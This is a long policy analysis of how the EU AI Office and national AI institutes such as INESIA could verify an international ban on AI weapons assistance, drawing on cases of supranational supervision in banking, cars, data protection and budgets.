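One serious argument on the other side is that research and prototype models fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model if it serves only internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines likewise count internal use as placing on the market only if it is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

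The Act also excludes scientific research but doesn't define it, so Pistillo borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study one dangerous behaviour would be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next product would not. He concedes that scale is a doubtful test, because some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a huge scale.

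The Act's exclusion for science matters more for weapons than for most other risks. A university could train a model solely to predict how changes to a virus affect its spread. This might be the kind of model a ban was meant to control, but the Act would probably not apply to it because its purpose was scientific.

On balance, the Office would have a reasonable case for inspecting a powerful internal model that a developer's staff in the EU used every day to run its services, but a weak one for inspecting a model that a few researchers kept in a laboratory in California. Article 2 covers systems abroad if people use their output in the EU, but that rule applies to AI systems rather than models, and the output might never leave the laboratory.

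The Code of Practice provides a partial way around this. According to Pistillo, it expects providers of models that the Act covers to assess systemic risks over the model's whole life, including during development. If a company plans to sell a model in Europe, the Office could therefore ask what the company learned months before release about the model's knowledge of nerve agents. It couldn't use this route for a model that the company never meant to release.

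Even with full access, the Office would learn something about the state only if the developer worked for the government or the government was supposed to supervise it.

### Why evidence about companies still counts

A ban would probably oblige states to control private companies as well as their own laboratories, as the existing weapons conventions do. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. A state that let a company sell a nerve agent would break the convention even if no official was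 involved.

A similar duty for AI would make regulating providers part of compliance. A state could cite its laws, inspections and orders to companies to change their models. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent genocide as requiring a state to use all means reasonably available to it, whether or not they succeed. If a court read a weapons ban the same way, a single harmful answer from a chatbot would not put a state in breach. Results from many AI Office tests would help show whether the state was serious about controlling its companies.

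The value of this evidence depends on where other states expect a breach. For example, they might see a 70 percent chance that a state is keeping a ban, a 20 percent chance of a breach in a military laboratory and a 10 percent chance of one by a company, and rule out both breaches at once. If perfect tests of every company found nothing, their confidence that the state was keeping the ban would rise only to 78 percent. If they instead put the chance of a breach at 5 percent for the military and 25 percent for companies, the same result would raise their confidence to 93 percent. Testing companies might therefore be nearly enough for a state without a military AI programme, but it would leave most of the doubt in place for a state with a large one.

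The Chemical Weapons Convention has always checked states as well as companies. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants and have watched states destroy their military stockpiles. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another state, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so states have to judge each other's compliance from declarations, intelligence and published research. An AI ban that the AI Office checked only through companies would have weaker verification than the chemical convention but stronger verification than the biological one.

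If France joined a ban, it would have a duty to prevent private assistance, but the European Commission would hold most of the powers over French model providers. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the Commission's FAQ, but they can't send an Article 92 evaluation team. If the Office neglected a French company, other states would hold France responsible. France would also need its own prohibition on such assistance, since the AI Act contains none.

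### What a real mandate would need

States would first have to agree on a treaty that forbids weapons assistance, defines how much help is prohibited, specifies whether government laboratories are covered, and names who may inspect them. The treaty would also need a clause that lets the EU join. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are open only to states, so the EU is not a party to either, but other treaties, such as the United Nations climate convention, admit "regional economic integration organisations".

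The EU would then need authority to negotiate. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, where the member states' governments vote, authorises negotiations and appoints the negotiator. The EU could claim authority over the part about companies, because an international agreement on models would affect the common rules in the AI Act. Member states would keep authority over defence laboratories. The result would probably be a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states would join and each state would have to ratify under its own constitution. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, but it needs unanimity on subjects where the EU's internal decisions also require it, such as defence, so one government could block that part of the agreement.

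On the EU's behalf, the Commission signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in September 2024. That convention has a national security carve-out much like the one in the AI Act, as Verfassungsblog points out. If governments negotiated a weapons ban with a similar carve-out, the ban would be weakest where a state's own conduct was at issue.

Finally, the AI Act would need amending to give the Office the task of checking compliance with the treaty, the power to issue findings that other states could rely on, and legal grounds to evaluate models that providers had not placed on the market. The Office would also need permission to share more of what it finds. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries under confidentiality arrangements, but a treaty body or a foreign defence ministry may not count as a regulator.

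An amendment covering the commercial models would be fairly straightforward. The Act rests on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise rules for the single market. A common weapons standard for models on sale in the EU would fit that purpose. The European Parliament and Council also used Article 114 for the Omnibus.

Parliament and Council could not extend the AI Office's powers to defence laboratories by amending the AI Act. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because Article 114 gives the EU no general power to regulate, only a power to improve the market. Inspecting a ministry's secret model would not improve the market. A regulation also ranks below the Treaty on European Union, so an amended AI Act could not override Article 4(2). The member states would have to change the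 EU treaties, which all of them must ratify, or reach a separate agreement to admit the Commission's inspectors.

*Pringle* (2012) is a precedent for a separate agreement. The Court of Justice allowed euro-area states to give the Commission tasks under the treaty that set up their rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, partly because those tasks gave the Commission no power to make decisions of its own. An inspection report that left the parties to the ban to judge compliance would fit that reasoning better than a certificate that bound them.

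The EU can amend the Act quickly when governments agree. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it less than eight months later. An amendment for commercial models might pass about as quickly once a treaty existed. Access to defence laboratories would take much longer, because every government that runs one would have to consent.

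## Are supranational supervisors more credible than national ones?

If governments ever gave the Commission a mandate to check a weapons ban, other states would gain only if its reports were more credible than a national institute's. Experience with banks, cars and data protection suggests that supranational supervisors are usually tougher on companies than national ones, because they have less reason to protect them. But they sometimes know less, and a sceptic would be just as worried that a supervisor had missed a violation as that it had hidden one. The evidence on supranational supervision of governments is much scarcer and less favourable.

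### How much a clean report is worth

A supervisor is credible to the extent that its clean report should change a sceptic's mind. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a clean report if the state complies) ÷ (chance of a clean report if it does not)

If the ratio is 1, violators get clean reports as often as complying states do, and the sceptic learns nothing from one. If it is higher, the sceptic can convert their belief that a state complies into odds and multiply those odds by the ratio after a clean report. For example, a 70 percent belief means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. A ratio of 3 would raise those odds to 7, or a belief of 87.5 percent.

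A violator can get a clean report because inspectors missed the violation, or because they found it and someone suppressed the finding. If inspectors find a share d of violations and report a share r of what they find, a violator gets a clean report with probability 1 − d × r.

As in the first section, the numbers are invented. The sceptic starts at 70 percent, and 95 percent of complying states pass, whoever tests them. A national institute knows its country's laboratories and finds 90 percent of violations, but suppresses half of its findings. It reports 45 percent of violations and clears the violator in the other 55 percent. A supranational body, which acts for several states, knows the laboratories less well and finds 60 percent of violations, but suppresses only a tenth of its findings. It reports 54 percent of violations and clears the violator in the other 46 percent.

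| Who gives the clean report | Violations found | Findings reported | Chance that a violator gets it | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.73 | about 80% |
| Supranational body | 60% | 90% | 46% | 2.07 | about 83% |
| Both, with independent errors | – | – | 25% | 3.57 | about 89% |
| National institute that suppresses nothing | 90% | 100% | 10% | 9.5 | about 96% |

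The supranational body is more credible here, although it misses four times as many violations. If two testers clear complying states equally often, the one with the higher product of detection rate and reporting rate is more credible. In this example, the product is 0.54 for the supranational body and 0.45 for the national institute. If the supranational body reports 90 percent of its findings, it has to find more than half of all violations to be more credible than the national institute. The two would be equally credible if the national institute suppressed 40 percent of its findings instead of 50.

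This rule fails if one tester clears fewer complying states without catching more violators. If the supranational body cleared only 79 percent of complying states, its clean report would be no stronger evidence of compliance than the national institute's, so toughness alone does not make a supervisor credible.

The sceptic gains more from having both reports than from choosing the better one, but only if their errors are independent. If the supranational body relies entirely on the national institute's files, it never sees what the institute has hidden, so its clean report leaves the sceptic's belief at about 80 percent.

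Repeating the national test doesn't help much either. If the sceptic thinks the institute is equally likely to report everything or nothing, one clean report still raises belief in compliance to about 80 percent. A second clean report from the same institute adds less than one percentage point, because an institute that hid a violation once would probably hide it again.

### Why a supranational body might suppress less

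Outsiders can't observe an institute's suppression rate, so a sceptic has to infer it from the institute's incentives. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) explains why governments hand powers to bodies they don't control. Elected politicians find it hard to make believable long-term promises because a new majority can reverse them after an election. Giving the decision to someone else makes the promise harder to break.

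Majone's argument draws on monetary policy. A government may sincerely promise low inflation but be tempted to allow more before an election. In the economist Kenneth Rogoff's analysis, the government solves this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The EU treaties protect the independence of the European Central Bank (ECB), and member states can change them only unanimously, so no single government can remove that protection. Majone applies the same logic to regulators, and says that member states' commitment to European integration would lack credibility if they had not given powers to the Commission and the Court of Justice.

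A government that joined a weapons ban would face a similar temptation. When it signed, it might sincerely want its institute to publish every violation, but if the institute found two years later that a military laboratory had trained a prohibited model, the government would have strong reasons to keep the finding secret. Other states would therefore give less weight to even an honest institute's reports of compliance. The government could avoid this by giving the testing to a body it can't instruct or dismiss.

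Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* that states value these organisations for their centralisation and independence. Centralisation means having permanent staff and procedures, which makes joint work more efficient. Independence means that the organisation can act with some autonomy within a defined field, and often as a neutral party in disputes. If an American institute accused a Chinese laboratory of breaking a ban, Beijing could dismiss the accusation as a rival's move. That would be harder if the accusation came from a body to which both states belonged.

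Majone's history of medicines approval shows how little states may trust one another's findings. From 1975, a company with approval for a drug in one European country could ask at least five others to recognise it, and they had 120 days to approve or object. Although all of them used harmonised testing criteria, decisions took much longer than the rules allowed. In 1983 the Community reduced the minimum to two countries, but national regulators still objected to each other's approvals almost routinely. In 1993 the Community created a European medicines agency and a central procedure for a single authorisation covering the whole EU. Majone calls the agency the "great success story" of European regulation.

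The agency's scientific committees consisted of people from the national authorities. According to Majone, the committees still became more independent, because their members wanted an international reputation for good science and couldn't earn one by repeating their governments' views. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel might have the same incentive. The comparison has limits, since some of the objections to foreign drugs may have been meant to protect domestic manufacturers. A foreign government could also object to a weapons report for its own reasons.

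### Objections to the theory

Majone doubted that the Commission could remain the kind of delegate his theory requires. Many commissioners are politicians who later return to careers at home, so they find national pressure hard to resist. The Commission also needs governments' cooperation. As the European Parliament gained influence over who becomes a commissioner, Majone expected the Commission to acquire the same short time horizons as an elected government. He proposed giving powers to independent European agencies instead.

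His main example is the attempted takeover of De Havilland, a Canadian aircraft maker, by the French-Italian consortium ATR. The Commission's competition department recommended a ban. The Commission adopted it even though the French and Italian commissioners were opposed, as was the commissioner for industrial policy, who argued that European manufacturers needed to grow. But in January 1994, the Commission allowed a merger of three European tube manufacturers against the advice of its own merger specialists and the competition commissioner. In both cases, commissioners voted on a technical finding. Because the AI Office's acts are legally the Commission's, commissioners could vote in the same way on a finding about a European model.

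Governments may also delegate less freely than the theory supposes. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and separated powers delegated to save effort from powers delegated to make a promise credible. He found that legal constraints on the Commission were generally more common in the second group, although one would expect governments that wanted to bind themselves to leave it free there. A possible explanation is that governments delegate for the sake of credibility only where much is at stake, as it would be with a weapons ban, and then want safeguards against the body they have empowered.

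States can also refuse to believe a supranational body. Majone opens his article with the French and German governments refusing to accept the Commission's decision to lift the ban it had imposed on British beef exports because of mad cow disease. The Commission judged the beef safe and lifted the ban in 1999, but France relied on its own food safety agency's opinion and kept British beef out until 2002. By then the Commission had lost much of its reputation on the subject. Majone describes fears that the system had confused market and farming interests with the protection of health, and that governments had used its committees for their own economic ends. The Commission's earlier mistakes had made France think it more likely to clear something unsafe.

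### Bank examiners who take turns

The theory predicts that a supervisor further from the firms will report more violations. American banking offers an unusually clean test, because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The rotation follows a set schedule, so a bank can't choose the gentler examiner for a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave between 1996 and 2010. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a higher number means greater concern.

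Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions, and average ratings rose and fell as the two rotated. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the product of detection and reporting. If state and federal examiners did the same number of examinations and every downgrade was justified, state examiners reported 38 problems for every 62 that federal examiners did, or about 61 percent as many. For severe downgrades, the ratio is 31 to 69, or 45 percent. Other results suggest that federal examiners were mostly right, though they may have been too harsh in some cases. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks there repaid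 government aid less often. Banks with a wider gap between their federal and state ratings were also more likely to fail later.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Concern for local jobs would lower the share of problems examiners report, and a lack of staff would lower the share they find. Federal examiners thus seem to have had an advantage in both finding and reporting problems, unlike the supranational body in the invented example, which had to make up for being worse at finding them. The researchers found no support for explanations based on corruption or the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them.

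Some of the banks' reported figures also began to change as the federal examination approached, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as window-dressing for the tougher examiner. If so, the true difference between the examiners is larger than the measured one. A laboratory that knew when foreign inspectors were coming could similarly disguise a prohibited model, probably more easily than a bank can make its loans look better.

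The study covers only banks with good ratings at their previous examination, because only those took part in the rotation, so it is weaker evidence of how examiners treat a bank already in trouble. Federal agencies were not always strict either. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had two federal supervisors, and a congressional investigation attributed the failure largely to delays caused by their inconsistent oversight. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was removed from local politics, but that did not help when its income came from fees paid by the firms it supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office's supervision in 2007 after other federal agencies had begun to look harder at its business.

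### What changed when the European Central Bank took over

Euro area banking supervision is a closer parallel to the AI Office, because governments moved it from national authorities to an EU institution. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks, about 130 at the start, while national authorities have continued to supervise the smaller ones. The rules stayed the same for both groups.

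*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) examines risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan, at 43 German banks, 29 of which came under ECB supervision. The banks calculate these weights with their own models, which supervisors approve and monitor. Similarly, AI providers assess the risks of their own models, and the AI Office reviews the assessments. To separate the effect of supervision from changes in the borrowers, the paper compares loans to the same company from banks in the two groups.

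After the change, the risk weights of the banks supervised by the ECB rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those of other banks. The loss rates on the loans didn't change, so the banks hadn't started making riskier loans. The paper concludes that the ECB demanded more capital for the same risk.

Haselmann and colleagues also found evidence of bias under the German authorities. Large banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, yet lost about 0.6 percentage points more on those loans. After the ECB took over, the difference in risk weights disappeared. The German authorities hadn't favoured struggling banks, as they might have done to protect the local economy. Haselmann and colleagues therefore suspect that they favoured large banks because such banks could offer supervisors jobs or spend more on lobbying. This differs from the American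 finding that local unemployment mattered and the revolving door did not. Either motive gives an outsider the same reason to doubt a clean report.

The size of the change depended on who did the work. The ECB's teams combine its own staff with national supervisors, and a team's head can't come from the country where the bank is headquartered. The ECB was badly short of staff at first, so national supervisors filled most of the places on the teams for its smaller banks. Without those banks, the increase in risk weights was larger, at 8.4 points. Supranational supervision seems to change less if the same people keep doing the inspections.

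The ECB did worse on information. The paper measures how well each group's models separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. The score rose from 0.518 to 0.585 at banks under national supervision, but fell from 0.634 to 0.614 at the larger banks under the ECB. The paper describes a trade-off in which the central supervisor treats banks more equally but knows less about them. The drop was small, though, and the ECB banks' models still scored higher. Part of the drop may have come from the early staff shortage rather than from the ECB's distance from the banks.

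Other research supports the finding that the ECB made a difference, but not always the explanation. Alves, Marques and Silva (2022) compared banks under the ECB with similar banks in European countries outside the system. The ECB's banks became able to withstand larger losses, and the effect was stronger in countries where supervisors had more discretion, where leniency would have been easiest. But some economists attribute the ECB's effect on lending to its larger and better resources, not to different incentives. If they are right, a government could make its national institute just as effective by paying for more and better staff, though other states would still not know whether the institute suppressed its findings.

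Tougher supervision also moved risk elsewhere. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10 percent more than other banks did, and smaller banks under national supervision took on more of the risky borrowers. Under a weapons ban, prohibited work could similarly move to laboratories that the supranational inspectors can't enter.

### Diesel cars

Before the diesel emissions scandal, car makers in the EU needed approval from only one member state, and every other state had to accept it. The approving authority was often in a country where the manufacturer employed many voters. EU law prohibited test-cheating software like Volkswagen's but left enforcement to the member states, and the cheating came to light only after American researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road.

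The Commission also responded poorly. Its Joint Research Centre published road measurements in 2011 showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. High emissions did not prove that a manufacturer had cheated, and the Commission had little power to investigate manufacturers. It worked on a new road test instead. In 2017 a European Parliament committee of inquiry criticised member states for not enforcing the prohibition, and the Commission for not following up its own researchers' findings. In the terms of the example, the supranational body had detected a good part of the problem but reported it as a technical difficulty.

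A dispute over Fiat Chrysler showed more directly how national authorities treat their own manufacturers. In 2016 German authorities told the Commission that some Fiat Chrysler cars contained illegal devices. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. The Commission tried to mediate, then opened infringement proceedings against Italy in May 2017. The German authorities had been much slower to find similar devices in Volkswagen's cars. A foreign regulator may report more readily because it has no domestic company to protect, but it may also want to damage a competitor. Other states would therefore have to discount its accusations, although they could safely give more weight to its clean reports.

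EU governments responded by adding a second inspector. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, national authorities still approve cars, but the Commission can now test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per vehicle. Member states must also check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. This resembles having two independent reports, since the Commission can examine a car from the road without relying on the national authority's file. It is hard to say how much the change has improved reporting, because the EU introduced stricter road tests at about the same time and no group of countries kept the old system for comparison.

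### WhatsApp and the European Data Protection Board

EU data protection law gives the main role to the authority of the country where a company has its European headquarters. For many American technology companies that country is Ireland, which benefits from their taxes and jobs. Other national authorities can object to a draft decision, and if the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board issues a binding decision.

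In December 2020 the Irish authority sent the others a draft decision that proposed fining WhatsApp 30 to 50 million euros for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Eight authorities objected. In July 2021 the Board found further infringements, told the Irish authority to reconsider the fine, and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The final fine was 225 million euros, at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed. In a case about Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, the Irish draft contained no fine. The Board required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta 1.2 billion euros.

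The two cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence of how supervisors behave on average. Only disputed drafts reach the Board, so the most lenient ones are over-represented. A larger fine also isn't necessarily more accurate. In banking, later failures and loan losses helped show which supervisor had been right, but no later event can show how large WhatsApp's fine should have been.

The Board is also less supranational than its name suggests, because it consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Most of its members had no stake in the company's presence in Ireland. A group of national AI institutes that voted on each other's reports might therefore gain some of the same benefit without the Commission, if its members didn't trade favours.

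The Board worked from the Irish file, so it could correct a lenient conclusion but would have struggled to correct an investigation that left out important evidence. In a weapons case, the peers would need the raw test results, including the dangerous answers, and governments would be reluctant to share those with 26 others.

### When the state is under inspection

In each of these cases the supervisor was checking a company. The finding that more distant supervisors are less lenient is the one most likely to hold for a weapons ban. American state examiners went easier on banks when local jobs were at risk, and a government that had broken a treaty would have far more to lose from an honest report about itself. It is therefore reasonable to assume that national institutes would report a smaller share of their own governments' violations. If an institute found 90 percent of these violations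 but suppressed nine-tenths of what it found, its clean report would raise the sceptic's belief in compliance only from 70 to 71 percent.

A supranational body checking a ban on AI weapons assistance would probably lose much more information than the ECB did. Banks must give their supervisor their records, and the ECB could fill its teams with national staff who already knew them, but the Commission has no right to enter a defence laboratory. In the previous section's example, other states put two-thirds of the risk of a breach in military laboratories and one-third in companies. If the supranational body found 60 percent of the companies' violations and none of the military's, it would find 20 percent overall. If it reported 90 percent of what it found, its clean report would raise other states' belief in compliance to about 73 percent. That is slightly better than the biased institute's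 clean report would do, but other states would learn little from either.

A correction like the one in the WhatsApp case is also unlikely to work for weapons. The Board could bind the Irish authority because a regulation gave it that power. Member states have given no EU body a similar power over national security.

The Commission has experience of checking governments in one area, their budgets. EU rules limit a government's deficit to 3 percent of national income. Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, depended on figures from national authorities and had doubted Greece's for years. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from under 4 percent to more than 12, and the final figure exceeded 15. Member states had resisted giving Eurostat powers to audit them and agreed only in 2010, after the crisis had begun. The Commission used its new powers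 to investigate Spain and found that the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending, and in 2015 the Council fined Spain about 19 million euros.

The Valencia case suggests that the Commission will report on a member state if it has access to its accounts. But misreporting by a regional government is easier to expose than a decision by a national leader, and the Commission has been more cautious with large countries. When a journalist asked in 2016 why France had received so much leeway on its deficit, Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, answered "because it is France". Even when the Commission wants to act, governments can stop it. In November 2003 the Council rejected the Commission's recommendation and put the deficit procedures against France and Germany on hold.

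A sceptic should therefore probably assume a different reporting rate for each state. If the supranational body reported 90 percent of its findings about small states but only half of those about large ones, a clean report on a large state would raise belief to 76 percent, compared with 80 percent for the national institute's clean report in the original example. The supranational body would then be less credible than the national one for large states, which are the most likely to have military AI programmes. It would remain more credible for small states, as long as they gave it access.

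A joint team could combine the national institute's knowledge with the supranational body's independence. As in the ECB's model, a foreigner would lead it, and its members would include staff from the inspected state who know the laboratories. The foreign members would have to run some tests themselves and see the raw results, since otherwise a clean report from the team would only repeat the national institute's. They would also need the right to publish a dissenting report, because a government that couldn't stop an inspection might still be able to block the team's conclusions.

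## How independent and how capable are the AI Office and the national institutes?

The AI Office has more legal power over AI companies than any national institute in Europe, but it relies on contractors and member states for most of its knowledge of weapons. The French and British institutes have closer contact with people who handle state secrets, but neither can force a company to give it access to a model. The earlier comparison of national and supranational bodies used invented rates for how often each finds a violation and reports it. The real rates depend on who directs and funds each body, on its staff and knowledge, and on what it can demand from companies.

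| Body | Who directs it | Who pays | Staff | Knowledge of weapons, access to secrets | Power over providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | The European Commission | EU budget | About 145, with 35 to 40 or slightly more on the strongest models | Mostly contractors and outside experts; member states vet staff for clearances | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
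| INESIA (France) | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with a directorate of the economy ministry | French state | Staff of its four member bodies | Strong on cyber attacks; the secretariat handles state secrets | None |
| National Cybersecurity Agency (Italy) | The prime minister | Italian state | Several hundred, mostly on cybersecurity | Strong on cyber attacks; handles state secrets | None; supervises AI systems |
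| AESIA (Spain) | The digital ministry | Spanish state | Several dozen planned posts | No weapons remit | None; supervises AI systems |
| Federal Network Agency (Germany) | The federal government | Federal budget | About 3,000, few of them on AI | No weapons remit | None; supervises AI systems |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | The British government | British state | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical | Tests weapons risks and works with defence scientists | None; companies give access voluntarily |

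### What the member states have set up

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. According to InDiplomacy, its two lead bodies are the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which belongs to the prime minister's office and protects state secrets, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which promotes French industry. A finding against a French model could therefore be unwelcome to both.

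INESIA brings together four existing bodies "without creating a new legal structure", Campus France reports. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data specialists who help regulators examine digital platforms. ANSSI is part of the defence and security secretariat, while the other three answer to civilian ministries. Because INESIA is not a legal entity, it has no independence that a law could protect. Other states would have to treat its reports as statements by the French government.

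INESIA doesn't enforce the AI Act either. France divides that work among many authorities by sector. For example, the data protection authority, CNIL, supervises recruitment AI and the police's use of live facial recognition (Mondaq). LNE (2025) lists support for regulation as one of INESIA's three missions, alongside evaluating models and securing advanced ones.

Italy went further in combining security with supervision. A law of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main supervisor of AI systems on the Italian market and the contact point for EU institutions. The agency answers to the prime minister. The same law exempts the agency's national security work, so it both supervises companies under the AI rules and uses AI outside them. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but doesn't forbid a government from placing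 them under its prime minister.

Spain's supervisor is a civilian body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which has worked from A Coruña since 2024 under the ministry for digital transformation. Of the national bodies in the table, it has the weakest ties to the security services, but it is poorly placed to judge a weapons risk because Spain's specialists in classified systems work at the National Cryptologic Centre, which belongs to the intelligence service.

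Germany's implementing bill, which the federal cabinet approved in early 2026, gives the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, the energy and telecoms regulator. The bill adds an independent chamber for sensitive uses, such as AI in policing. The Federal Office for Information Security, which answers to the interior ministry, has more experience attacking and defending AI systems.

France and the Commission were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but Germany, Italy and Spain were not. Authorities in those three countries mainly check products, such as software that ranks job applicants. A ban on AI weapons assistance that relied on national institutes within the EU would at first depend largely on the French one, and France is also home to Mistral AI, the EU's best-known developer of large models.

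### Forty people for the strongest models

The AI Office as a whole has grown slowly, from the European Commission's earlier figure of more than 125 staff to about 145 when enforcement began. Most of them don't supervise the strongest models. That is the job of the AI Safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3, and reports disagree slightly about its size:

- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people.
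- tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico, counts 37.
- Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had "over 40", according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Fortune (2026) reports that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but these may be the unit's existing staff, since it already had about that many. Adding 38 new people would have roughly doubled the unit, yet in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times article that still put it at about 40.

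Pisonero Hernández reports that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A security engineer can tell whether a model has found a working way into a network, but usually can't tell whether its advice on growing a pathogen for a weapon would work.

Outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are about four times the safety unit's 40, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the compliance unit also deals with general-purpose models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the German MEP Axel Voss asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units together. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the work will probably take more than 150 people.

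A rough calculation with invented numbers gives a similar result. Suppose 15 providers each release three models with systemic risk a year, and testing one model for one kind of risk takes four people two months. Testing all 45 models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, counted as one kind, would take 30 people working full time for a year. Testing them for five kinds of risk would take 150 people. A unit of 40 that did nothing else could test 12 of the 45 models for all five kinds. It could test more by skipping minor updates, but it also has to answer providers' letters, read their reports and prepare cases.

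The unit has had trouble hiring. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, led it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head it. He had previously worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal.

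Transformer attributes the Office's difficulty in hiring mainly to pay and procedure. Advertised salaries ran from about 55,000 to 120,000 dollars, with little tax, while leading AI companies pay some technical staff seven-figure packages. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office is under pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. It has still recruited good people, including a researcher from Oxford, a former Google employee and a scientist from the British institute. But at least two of its staff moved the other way in 2025.

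The AI Office has been short of money from the start. Euronews (2024) reports that in early 2024 Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked the Commission how it would pay for the new Office and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission answered that it didn't expect additional financing in the EU budget running to 2027. It planned to staff the Office with about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from its own departments.

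Two years later, ministers from the same three countries joined six others, led by Austria, in opposing 2,500 additional Commission posts for 2028 to 2034. Portfolio's *Lázadás az EU-ban* (2026) puts the cost of those posts at 1.4 billion euros, or about 80,000 euros a year for each post if all were filled for seven years. At that rate, going from 40 supervisors to 160 would cost less than 10 million euros a year and use about 5 percent of the new posts. The ministers' letter objected to the Commission's growth in general, not to the AI Office in particular, but a freeze on posts would make it harder to hire evaluators.

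The AI Act also doesn't fund the Office through a levy on the companies it supervises. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay an annual fee that covers the Commission's supervision costs. A similar fee on providers of models with systemic risk would spare the Office some arguments over the EU budget. But fees can give a regulator a reason to please the firms that pay it, as they did for the American thrift regulator described earlier. A levy that companies couldn't escape by choosing another supervisor would largely avoid that problem.

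### How separate is the AI Office from security ministries?

One argument for using the AI Office to check a weapons ban is that it is outside the chain of command of the security ministries that might want the banned capability. It belongs to the Commission's department for communications networks, and no defence or interior ministry can give it orders. Virkkunen's portfolio does include security (Help Net Security gives her full title as Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy), but she has no army or intelligence service.

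Governments can still learn what the Office is doing, because each member state chooses its own representative on the AI Board, which hears about evaluations in advance. A government could send an official from a cybersecurity agency, or the representative could tell colleagues in a ministry. If the Office planned to evaluate a model from a company that also supplied a member state's armed forces, that state might warn the company or press the Commission to wait.

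The AI Office is also linked to a national institute through one of its contractors. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists Capgemini, the consultancy Wavestone, and LNE as the members of the consortium for cyber tests. LNE is therefore helping the Office design its cyber tests while belonging to an institute that the French defence and security secretariat co-leads. ANSSI reports that LNE also signed a joint analysis of cyber risks to AI systems with the French defence ministry's AI agency.

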